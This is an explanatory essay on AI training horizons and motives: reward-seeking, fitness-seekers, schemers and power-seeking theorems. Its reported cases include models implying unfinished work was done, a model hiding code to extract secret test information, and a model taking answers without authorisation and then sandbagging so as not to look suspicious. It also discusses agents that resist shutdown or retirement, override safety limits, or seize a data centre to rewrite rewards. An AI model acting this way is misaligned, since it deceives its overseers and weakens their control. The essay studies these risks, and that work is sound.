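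The closest recent experiment uses prompts instead of training. In *Coopshift* (2026), language models saw records of earlier play in seven games and made one decision. One prompt told them that this was the final round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round and told them to maximise their long-run points. The second prompt could raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game and the model. Because that prompt told the models what to aim for, the experiment measures how they respond to instructions about the future. Training could have given them a quite different horizon.

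### Goals that outlast the episode

A goal that outlasts the episode can earn the same reward as one that ends with it, as in the data-centre case. An agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might come to want coins over all time, and training would not correct this unless the agent gave up coins during the ten minutes to get more afterwards. Carlsmith thinks goals do not come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still want it solved afterwards.

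*Non-myopia stories* gives a reason training might even favour the longer goal. "Collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight", and training may favour simpler goals because they take less to represent. People are a loose precedent, since some care about what happens a trillion years from now, although evolution has had only a few billion years to select for anything.

Training also works against a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward now. In Carlsmith's example, the model spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. It earns no reward, and the update makes such letters less likely. Developers can create these conflicts on purpose by offering the coin collector more coins later in exchange for fewer now, then training it not to accept. This should work best on a model that does not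 yet know it is in training, because one that knows and wants to keep its long-term goal may refuse the offer to avoid having that goal trained away.

A model might also acquire a longer horizon by thinking about what it wants. Early training could give it a mix of habits and preferences that mostly favour coins, and it might later conclude that it "really" wants as many coins as possible for ever. Carlsmith is wary of this story because capable people often don't reflect in this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

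Training could even lengthen the horizon, because deceptive alignment can increase reward. *Non-myopia stories* describes a stamp collector that wants only blue stamps and loses reward by passing up the others. If it came to care about blue stamps over the long term, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training. That would raise its reward, so the updates might favour the longer horizon. But gradient descent works through tiny changes, each of which has to help, and a slightly longer horizon doesn't help if the model expects that its developers could still correct it within that time. Carlsmith compares this with trying to turn a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doubts that training would lengthen the horizon this way but does not rule it out, because intuitions about what small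 changes can achieve in a very large network are unreliable.

An agent can also act for the future without caring about it. If somebody offers the stamp collector stamps today on the condition that it first guarantees payment tomorrow, it will arrange the payment to get the stamps. A language model that imitates a particular businessman might likewise pursue his ten-year plans for as long as the imitation lasts.

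### Longer episodes and forecasts as rewards

Developers often want an agent that can handle long projects, and they may deliberately lengthen its horizon, most directly by training it on longer episodes. An agent that gets its reward after a month has reason to care about the whole month, including any chance to seize control of the reward during that time. Training still gives it no direct reason to care about the month after. Carlsmith suspects that long episodes still make goals that extend past the episode somewhat more likely, because the agent gets used to predicting distant consequences and can more easily form goals about things it already thinks about. He calls part of this a hazy intuition, and no experiment supports it.

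Long episodes soon become impractical. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year for each reward. It can instead reward actions that look likely to raise next year's profit. *MONA* relies on this combination of short-sighted training and far-sighted approval. *Non-myopia stories* describes a coding agent whose reward depends on a programmer's guess at how many users each new feature will attract. The agent might learn to make a similar forecast and use it to choose features.

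The agent might just as easily learn to produce features that impress the programmer. Carlsmith adds that a forecast distinguishes between long-term goals less well than the eventual result would. A supervisor might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but fail to see that it will also do a great deal of harm elsewhere. A supervisor who waited the three years could reward only plans that had done no such harm. Judging an agent by forecasts could therefore give it a long horizon and a goal that nobody intended.

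These cases are hard to fit into the definition of an incentivized episode, because Carlsmith counts only consequences that happen and then affect the update. If a supervisor predicts next year's profit perfectly, the updates are the same as if the supervisor had waited a year, but by Carlsmith's definition the incentivized episode stays short. He concedes that it is more natural in such cases to say that training "directly pressures" the model towards the longer-term goal, and that a precise definition is tricky.

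A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that the concept is confused and that some of his conclusions therefore fail. Developers with excellent tools for reading a network could reward the internal patterns that amount to caring about events after some date. The reward would come immediately, but the commenter thinks it would be very odd to say that it puts no direct pressure on the model to care about later events. The commenter compares this to keeping a number x small, which also keeps x² small, whichever of the two one adjusts. Similarly, if good performance within the episode reliably goes with a concern for what comes after, training will favour both.

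The commenter seems right that no definition can establish what training encourages. The narrower causal claim, that an event after the last update cannot have changed the network, still holds. If training ended at midnight, the pump failure on day 30 cannot have led to a penalty for the override, but training might still have favoured agents that care about pumps. Carlsmith's argument against long-term goals is therefore less reassuring than its wording suggests, and how much less depends on which concerns tend to accompany good performance. The commenter is unsure how often training would actively push towards longer-term goals.

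### Rewards revised after the fact

Developers can also keep short episodes and correct the rewards later. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 because its program passes every test. Three months later, an audit finds that the program leaks customers' data, so the developers change the recorded reward to −1 and run the update again. If they do this regularly, training favours actions whose reward is high after all revisions. The incentivized episode, by Carlsmith's definition, then stretches from the action to the last revision.

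It would be natural for a developer to reward an agent immediately and revise the reward as more information arrives. Training would not have to wait for that information but could still benefit from it. The agent should get better at planning far ahead, which would make it more useful. It would also have less reason to fool the person who gives the first score, because somebody may check more carefully later.

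An agent trained in this way might accept a low reward now because it expects a higher one after revision. If it saw a way to take over the data centre and rewrite its own record, poor scores in the meantime would not deter it.

That conclusion seems to assume that the agent wants reward for its own sake. An agent that had learned to avoid hurting people would gain nothing by changing its scores. But the updates could still lengthen its horizon by strengthening its concern for something that leads to reward in the long run. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the agent cares about. A long-term version of wanting people to be happy might be fairly harmless.

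It is also unclear how far ahead developers would train agents to look. In a race to release new models, they would probably prefer training that finishes quickly, which could leave an agent more short-sighted than the people who run it. Even regular revisions might extend its concerns by only a few months.

A few months would be enough for the data centre. Once the pumps failed, the developers could revise the reward for the override, and the agent would learn to leave the pumps alone. They could not do the same after self-defeating harm, because no developers would be left to update the agent. Training can discourage that kind of harm only through simulations, forecasts or smaller accidents that resemble it.

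### Episodes and tasks in 2026

For a chatbot, an episode can be a single answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the episode's length depends partly on the model's behaviour, because the episode ends when the model produces a marker that closes its response. Some developers limit the length by giving no reward to answers that exceed a certain number of tokens (words or word fragments). Agents that fix software generate much longer records, often tens of thousands of tokens according to *WAR* (2026).

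The longest episodes now last for hours. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trains agents to build whole software projects. One attempt can involve hundreds of exchanges with the environment and nearly a million tokens. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen 3.8, used 700,000 tokens per attempt. Training it for 48 steps raised its score from 52.5% to 58.5% on a test of building software from written descriptions.

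The agent may hand parts of the job to helper agents, or summarise its earlier work when its context window fills up. The developers select parts of an attempt for training, and every selected part gets the same credit, as in the bug-fixing example. An instruction given to a helper in the first few minutes can therefore earn credit for a result hours later, with no discount for the delay. By Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode is at least several hours long.

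The same paper shows why developers don't simply switch to episodes that last months. The algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so it has to wait for the slowest one, and expensive processors can sit idle while it waits. Alibaba's system reduces this idle time by moving processors between running the agents and updating the network. It also scores partial progress when an attempt runs out of time, so the algorithm can learn from unfinished projects.

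Reports of agents that can do a day's work or more usually measure that work by how long it would take a human, so the agents' episodes may be shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The agent is typically several times faster than the expert.

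Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

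METR has since revised its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. This matters for training because reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Developers who want agents to do such work will probably have to rely more on forecasts or later revisions. Both can lengthen an agent's horizon in ways that can't be seen from the episode's length.

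More capable models can take less time per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the new model scored 72.6% on a set of computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Training episodes of an hour or two can therefore be long enough for a model to learn work that takes people days.

It is also unclear whether a model would learn its time limit in hours. Carlsmith points out that steps, tokens or keystrokes may be more natural units for it, and thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. For example, an agent trained on attempts of 300 exchanges might come to care about whatever happens within 300 exchanges. Those could take an afternoon in training, but most of a year if the agent later managed a building site and had to wait a day for each reply.

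## Reward-seeking and related motives

An agent that cares only about the next 300 exchanges might want the software to work, the tests to pass, its score to be high, or the developers to keep using it. All four motives can produce the same behaviour in training, but they produce different behaviour when the agent finds a way to get the score without doing the work, or when getting the score would lead its developers to replace it.

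### The behavioral selection model

Reinforcement learning favours motives that lead an agent to do whatever gets those motives reinforced. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use this principle to predict what AIs will want. A trained network contains many cognitive patterns, their term for computations that influence its actions. One pattern might make a robot more likely to reach for litter it sees. If picking up litter earns reward, the training update gives that pattern more influence over the robot's actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the agent expects to bring about a particular result. The result can be as modest as every opening bracket having a closing one.

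Mallen and Shlegeris compare motives using a diagram of causes and effects for a coding agent. The agent's actions determine how many tests its program passes and how highly a reward model (a second network that judges the work) rates it. The reward is the sum of these two scores, and it determines how much influence the patterns behind those actions will have once the developers deploy the agent. A motive is fit to the extent that acting on it increases its own influence in deployment.

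A desire for correct code is not perfectly fit if some tests are wrong. If one test in ten is wrong, an agent with this motive passes nine, while an agent that wants reward passes all ten. Fitness can also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where the training program records rewards. As long as passing tests is the only way to raise that number, the agent earns as much reward as a reward-seeker. Once it learns to edit the file directly, it can raise the number without earning any reinforcement.

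Factors other than selection also shape motives. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a prior probability. Selection corresponds to the evidence, and an "implicit prior" covers everything else that makes a motive more or less likely to arise. Current models, for example, still behave much like the texts they first learned to imitate. Many probably never try some of the tricks that would have raised their reward during training, so training never reinforces those tricks. The order of events may matter too, because a model caught using a crude trick early on may never try the subtle version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model will not help much if motives depend heavily on such accidents.

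### Fitness-seekers, schemers and patchworks

Several different motives could earn the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants a close cause of selection such as reward. A schemer wants something that being selected would help it achieve, such as long-term power. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "kludge" for a patchwork of many narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. It might include a habit of pleasing the reward model and a separate habit of passing tests even when the tests are wrong.

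Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that training may favour fitness-seekers over schemers because less of a fitness-seeker's reasoning goes unused. A schemer seeks reward because reward serves its long-term goal, so it has to be ready to stop if something else would serve that goal better. If seeking reward is always the best plan during training, the agent never uses the reasoning that would lead it to stop. That reasoning may disappear or never form, which would leave an agent that seeks reward for its own sake.

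The argument depends on the extra reasoning going unused. An agent that works on long projects constantly checks whether its current step serves a later goal, and a schemer could perhaps use the same mechanism to check whether seeking reward still serves its own goal. A schemer might also sometimes give up reward during training, for example by deliberately doing poor work on safety research. That would keep the reasoning in use, but the schemer would also receive less reinforcement.

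Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, but few goals amount to fitness-seeking, so schemers seem more likely if training selects roughly at random among motives that score well. Pressure to reason quickly favours fitness-seekers over schemers because they skip a step of reasoning, but it favours patchworks even more, since habits need hardly any reasoning. Nobody has measured how much weight each of these considerations deserves.

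A patchwork is weak on unfamiliar tasks because it has no habit for them. If the agent still knows what would score well on such a task, the update strengthens whatever general motive made it act on that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorising each text. A patchwork could still do well enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because one motive for each kind would cover nearly everything. They cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that was motivated by reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation.

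A model with a patchwork of motives need not have a single time horizon. Its motives could extend only to the next test when it writes code, but through the following year when it plans a budget.

### Three kinds of fitness-seeker

A reward-on-the-episode seeker, the ordinary kind of reward-seeker, wants high reward on its current episode, which may not match a single conversation. For example, if developers give an agent a separate reward for admitting afterwards that it cheated, the confession belongs to a new episode, so a reward-seeker has no reason to protect the old episode's score.

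A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for its current action and does not care how much credit its other actions get. A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the one doing the work in deployment, whether or not this brings reward. Mallen describes all three as idealised and expects real systems to have less clear-cut motives.

| What it wants | Horizon | What would satisfy it | What it does when reward and survival conflict |
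|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | The end of the current episode | A high score for the episode | Takes the reward |
| Return on the action | The last reward that counts towards the current action | A high return for that one action | Takes whatever raises that return |
| Influence in deployment | The developers' next choice of model, or the whole period of use | Being the model that does the work | Gives up reward to stay in use |

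Survival here means that the developers keep using a model with the same motives. They give up almost nothing by assigning a reward-seeker a high score. How much they must give up to satisfy an influence-seeker depends on the influence it wants. One might be content to review code alongside other AIs, while another might insist on the most important work.

Developers could in principle tell these motives apart with what Mallen calls an honest test. They would put the AI in an isolated container, give it full control over its own weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and training, and tell it truthfully what they had done. The AI would probably understand that they might not deploy it if it misbehaved. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum anyway, while an influence-seeker should behave well.

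Getting the AI to believe the offer is difficult, since it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Even a model that had always pursued reward might refuse the offer. High reward and being selected went together throughout training, so when they first conflict, the model might naturally choose being selected. It would then be an influence-seeker, though its earlier behaviour would not have shown this.

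The motives lead to a similar split in behaviour in the data-centre case. Suppose the developers have announced that they will retire any model that overrides the pump limit. The reward-seeker overrides it to finish tonight's computation. The influence-seeker respects it, unless finishing the computation late would also get the model retired. If the developers had instead made no such threat and planned to replace the model in a week regardless, an influence-seeker that cared only about its own period of use would have no reason to protect pumps that will last another month.

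### One reward or several

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return for every action then equals that reward. A return-on-the-action seeker and a reward-on-the-episode seeker therefore behave identically, and training cannot favour one over the other.

A return-on-the-action seeker overrides the pump limit even if the reward comes at midnight, because the return for the override includes that reward. The agent described earlier, which cared only about immediate reward, had no reason to override in that case.

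Giving rewards at several points does not by itself set actions against each other. With ordinary discounting, the return at one step equals the present reward plus γ times the return at the next step:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

At each step, a return-on-the-action seeker wants a high reward for that step and a high return from the next step onward. Its next action will aim for that same later return, so the agent can leave later rewards to its later actions. Rewards that have already arrived do not count towards the current return. Suppose that, late in an episode, an agent found a way to raise the score for an earlier step. A seeker of total reward on the episode would use it, but a return-on-the-action seeker would gain nothing from doing so.

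The motives lead to more clearly different behavior under *MONA*, the method that combines short-sighted training with a supervisor's far-sighted approval. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then the program itself. If it writes thorough tests, it gets approval of 0.9 for them but only 0.5 for the program. If it writes weak tests, it gets 0.6 for them and 1 for the program, because any program passes. An agent that wants the highest total therefore writes weak tests, for a total of 1.6 rather than 1.4. If training credits each action only with its own reward, a return-on-the-action seeker writes thorough tests, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

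Here training favours the return-on-the-action seeker, because its behaviour matches what the update reinforces. Mallen suggests developers could create such an agent on purpose and then set the approval to zero in deployment, so that all its actions again work towards one final reward. The agent would then be as useful as an ordinary reward-seeker. But *MONA* might just as easily produce a mix of habits, and an agent that treats every word as a separate action may not have enough computation to find the best return for each one.

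Training can also separate the motives by accident. Many algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no further reinforcement. An agent that sacrificed a lot for an extremely high return would lose out to one that cared directly about its influence or stopped caring about return above a certain level.

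### Reward after training has ended

Once training ends, there may be no reward left to seek. Some developers will avoid this by continuing to train the model while people use it. Otherwise, the model's behaviour depends on exactly what it learned to seek. During training, the number in the log file, the number used to update the model and the score a reward model would give are all the same. In deployment the first two may no longer exist, but an agent could still try to do what a reward model would have rated highly. A narrower motive, such as passing tests, carries over even more easily.

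An agent that wants the actual reward might act as though it were still in training. Mallen distinguishes agents that always act on this possibility, however unlikely it seems, from agents that weigh it by its probability. Suppose the data-centre agent is in use and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is still in training. It values overriding the limit at 1 if it is in training and 0 if it isn't, and its other motives lead it to value avoiding damage to the pumps at 0.05. An agent that weighs the possibility by its probability values the override at 0.01, so it doesn't override the limit. At a 10% chance, it would value the override at 0.1 and go ahead. An agent that always acts as though it were in training overrides the limit in both cases.

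There is some reason to expect training to produce an agent that ignores the odds that it has been deployed. An agent that sometimes mistakes training for deployment will slack off and earn less reward. However, this pressure may be weak if the agent is never as confident during training that it has been deployed as it will be in actual deployment.

The length of the imagined episode also matters. A model trained on tasks of an hour or two might treat each task in deployment as an episode, or it might treat several months of continuous work as one. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026), Mallen considers an agent with overwhelming evidence that nobody is rewarding it. The agent might fall back on its other motives or start to reflect on what it wants, and he thinks the result would be very hard to predict.

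### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value reward for its own sake. In Turner's view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network. Rewarding an agent for picking up litter strengthens the computations that recognise litter, look for it and put it away, and these need not involve reward. People often treat a reward function instead as a measure of how good each outcome is, and expect the agent to adopt that measure.

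This predicts something like a patchwork of motives. Human evolution is a loose precedent. It selected people for the number of descendants they left, yet most people want food, friends and the welfare of their children. But our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for most of human evolution, whereas a language model has read about reinforcement learning before its own begins, so it could adopt "whatever the grader rewards" as a goal.

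Part of the disagreement is about the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disputed Turner's claim and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Q-learning is an easy example because it usually picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without comparing reward estimates to pick one. A language model trained with them would target reward only if it learned to predict reward and act on the prediction, and whether it does is an empirical question.

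Imperfect graders make it more likely that training teaches a model to care about reward. If guessing what the grader will prefer nearly always earns a little more reward, a model that aims only to complete the task keeps missing out on it. A sophisticated agent that already cared about the task might avoid situations that would teach it to care about reward instead, much as people avoid addictive drugs. That would be difficult if completing the task and maximizing reward called for different actions in almost every episode.

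Turner's claim is also compatible with agents wanting reward to some extent. It is about agents that value reward for itself, as their primary goal, and showing that an agent has this goal is harder than showing that it tends to cheat.

### Evidence of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as by editing tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could do this through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general desire for reward.

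Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) gives the most detailed account from everyday use. Greenblatt used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects whose results were hard to check. The models often skipped the trickier parts, then listed what they had done at length, implying that they had finished. Opus 4.5 tended to stop near the end of its context window of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens but often stopped between 500,000 and 700,000. When Greenblatt had other copies review the work, they sometimes accepted misleading write-ups, occasionally even after he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

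Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, because the models seem to pursue the appearance of success. He thinks much of it, perhaps most, comes from a patchwork of motives, and he doubts that it reflects deliberate sabotage or a coherent goal. He suspects that training on hard-to-grade tasks rewarded models for leaving out the parts where a failure would be obvious.

When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. That would fit a short-sighted agent that treats the question as a new episode and has no interest in protecting the old one. It would equally fit an agent that habitually answers direct questions honestly.

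He gives no rates, and he says his unusually demanding projects probably make the problem more common. In April he thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks. He expected it to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

Controlled tests have found more blatant cheating. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model was clearly seeking a better score, but this behavior does not show whether it wanted the score for its own sake, wanted to complete the task as it understood it, or had learned that probing for hidden tests usually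 helps.

Anthropic reported that one of its Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple habit of maximising the score would not have led it to do this. The model was considering how somebody would judge its result, but it need not have been thinking beyond the current episode, since a suspicious answer might have received no reward within that episode.

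### Models that reason about their graders

Some models write openly about reward while they work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the run that produced o3, an older OpenAI model. All the checkpoints were from before any safety training. On tests of alignment, the model wrote that it might be in such a test in 2% of attempts at first and 20.6% later. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased on tests of ability. In one example the model wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

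That sentence could have come from a typical reward-seeker. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over the same period, so a model can think a lot about reward without often cheating to get it. A schemer would also think about reward, because it needs reward to avoid correction.

Later training reduced reasoning about grading much more in one test than in another. In a test that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of attempts before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model in the first test had come to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down. They confirmed reasoning about grading in about 0.01% of a sample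 of ordinary internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Offering reward for unwanted acts

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests the motive more directly. The model has to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the instruction. The late o3 checkpoint, again from before safety training, followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It did so under several names for the reward, and it even worked out the hint when the researchers wrote it in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read.

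The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned. It also sometimes followed the hint when warned that humans would review its reasoning, and in some of those cases its reasoning came to treat the warning as a bluff.

One commenter concludes that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would behave like this, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid revealing a fault that its developers could correct. One of the researchers disagrees, arguing that the model had received only capabilities training and so had little reason to think that chasing reward would count against it. It might also have reasoned, correctly, that developers would deploy it despite such a small offence. The researcher doubts that this model was pursuing a long-term goal, given its limited abilities, but thinks the test cannot rule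 that out.

Another weakness of any hint in a prompt is that the model may recognise it as a trap. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that sided with the user over a stated grader because it thought the real grader would reward that. A reward-seeker could therefore pass such a test by doing what it thinks the real grader will reward.

Their own experiment therefore changed what models believed before the test began. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For example, the grader might favour building a list in a single expression while users favour a loop. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the models could not imitate an AI that obeyed the grader.

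The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a style:

gap = (rate when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The test must set two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one party, models assumed that everyone else shared that party's preference. As a result, a model trying to please users could look like one seeking reward.

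The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. That model had already favoured the grader before this training. The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's training, again without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents.

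The same method gave a striking result for honesty. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The documents set a grader that rewards finished tasks against leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
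|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's usual rate was close to 87%, so the change came mostly from the copy that believed the grader valued honesty. That copy kept its promise even though it had learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

The experiment also links reward hacking to reward-seeking. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned in training to edit their tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on short Python tasks. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so their training seems to have taught them something more general than how to edit tests. The difference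 between the two models matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the stronger reward-seeker.

This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model put what it thinks a grader wants ahead of what its developers want. It is weaker evidence about Turner's claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The experiment also didn't make a model choose between reward and its own continued use, so it cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker.

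Measurements inside models suggest that thinking about a grader affects behaviour, though perhaps not much. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers found signs that the model was aware of a grader even when it didn't mention one, especially in coding environments that were easy to exploit. Most of the time this seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work. Suppressing the awareness lowered the model's reward, but mainly by reducing habits of style and presentation that graders rewarded. It did not cause a severe increase in misbehaviour, and the awareness was weaker in deployment than in the training environments where it appeared.

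## Why a short horizon may prevent large-scale harm

An agent that wants a high score from its grader does not obviously want to rule the world. Carlsmith, in *Why focus on schemers in particular*, argues that reward-seekers are less frightening than schemers, partly because their goals end with the episode. Mallen makes a similar case in his essays for Redwood Research. The reasoning rests on four premises:

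- Power is useful mainly to agents that care about what happens later.
- Disempowering humanity takes more actions than a short episode contains.
- Instances that each want their own reward will not work together to take power.
- People can satisfy such agents so cheaply that the agents have little reason to rebel.

The argument depends on both premises, that episodes are short and that instances don't cooperate. If instances work together, short episodes offer little protection, because a thousand of them still contain plenty of actions.

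### Power and patience

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so many writers on AI risk expect capable agents to seek them whatever else they want. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a version of it into theorems. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

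Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest return the agent could get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a building and move freely among its three rooms. The reward function assigns each room and the shutdown state its own random number between 0 and 1, which the agent receives for every step it spends there. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number, while the building has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

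If γ is 0, the agent compares shutdown only with the room it would enter first, so the building is better under half of the possible reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the agent compares shutdown with the best of the three rooms, and the building is better under three quarters of them. For values of γ in between, the share is 1/2 + γ/4. The average gain from entering is γ/(4(1 − γ)), because the building is worth an average of 1/4 more than shutdown at every step after the first.

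| γ | Share of reward functions that favour the building | Average gain from entering it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 74.75% | 24.75 |

The theorems compare the shares of reward functions for which different actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging them among the states. Roughly, if one action leads to a copy of all the options that another action leads to, and perhaps more, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these arrangements as the second. This holds at every γ from 0 to 1. They rule out a tie only when γ is strictly between 0 and 1, and the table shows a tie at γ = 0.

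The theorems therefore do not imply that short-sighted agents avoid power. Even at γ = 0.1, slightly more reward functions favour the building. The formal measure of power does not fall with impatience, because the fraction cancels out the discounting. But a more impatient agent gains less from keeping its options open, so it would give up less to keep them. An agent at γ = 0.99 would gain almost 900 times as much from the building as one at γ = 0.1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a lemma showing that optimal policies are greedy when γ is close enough to 0.

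The more alarming results apply to very patient agents. Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown in a wide range of environments, but their proof covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They also warn that trained agents are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

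A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár also depends on patience. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem starts with an agent in an unfamiliar situation and a reward function that makes shutting down the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes some alternative better than shutdown, provided γ is high enough. If training leaves both reward functions equally likely, the probability of shutdown is at most 50%, and adding more such states makes shutdown even less likely. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the functions are equally likely. He points out that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either.

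Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more broadly that we can learn little from these theorems about what even a patient agent would do. Shutdown does badly in them because it counts as a single state. Suppose designers replaced it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same mathematics would favour Dreamland over the rest of the world. A sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike, so counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

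Thorstad adds that wanting power is very different from being willing to disempower humanity to get it. He has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. If AI systems have similar scruples, a long horizon is less dangerous than the theorems suggest, and shortening it improves safety less. This argument does not apply to a pure reward-seeker, which has no such scruples.

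### The price of avoiding shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) connects an agent's patience to what it will sacrifice. He considers agents that people can turn off with a button, and represents an agent's future as a list of how much it achieves at each step. For an agent whose goal is to discover facts, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means it discovers six facts, then two, then none because somebody has pressed the button.

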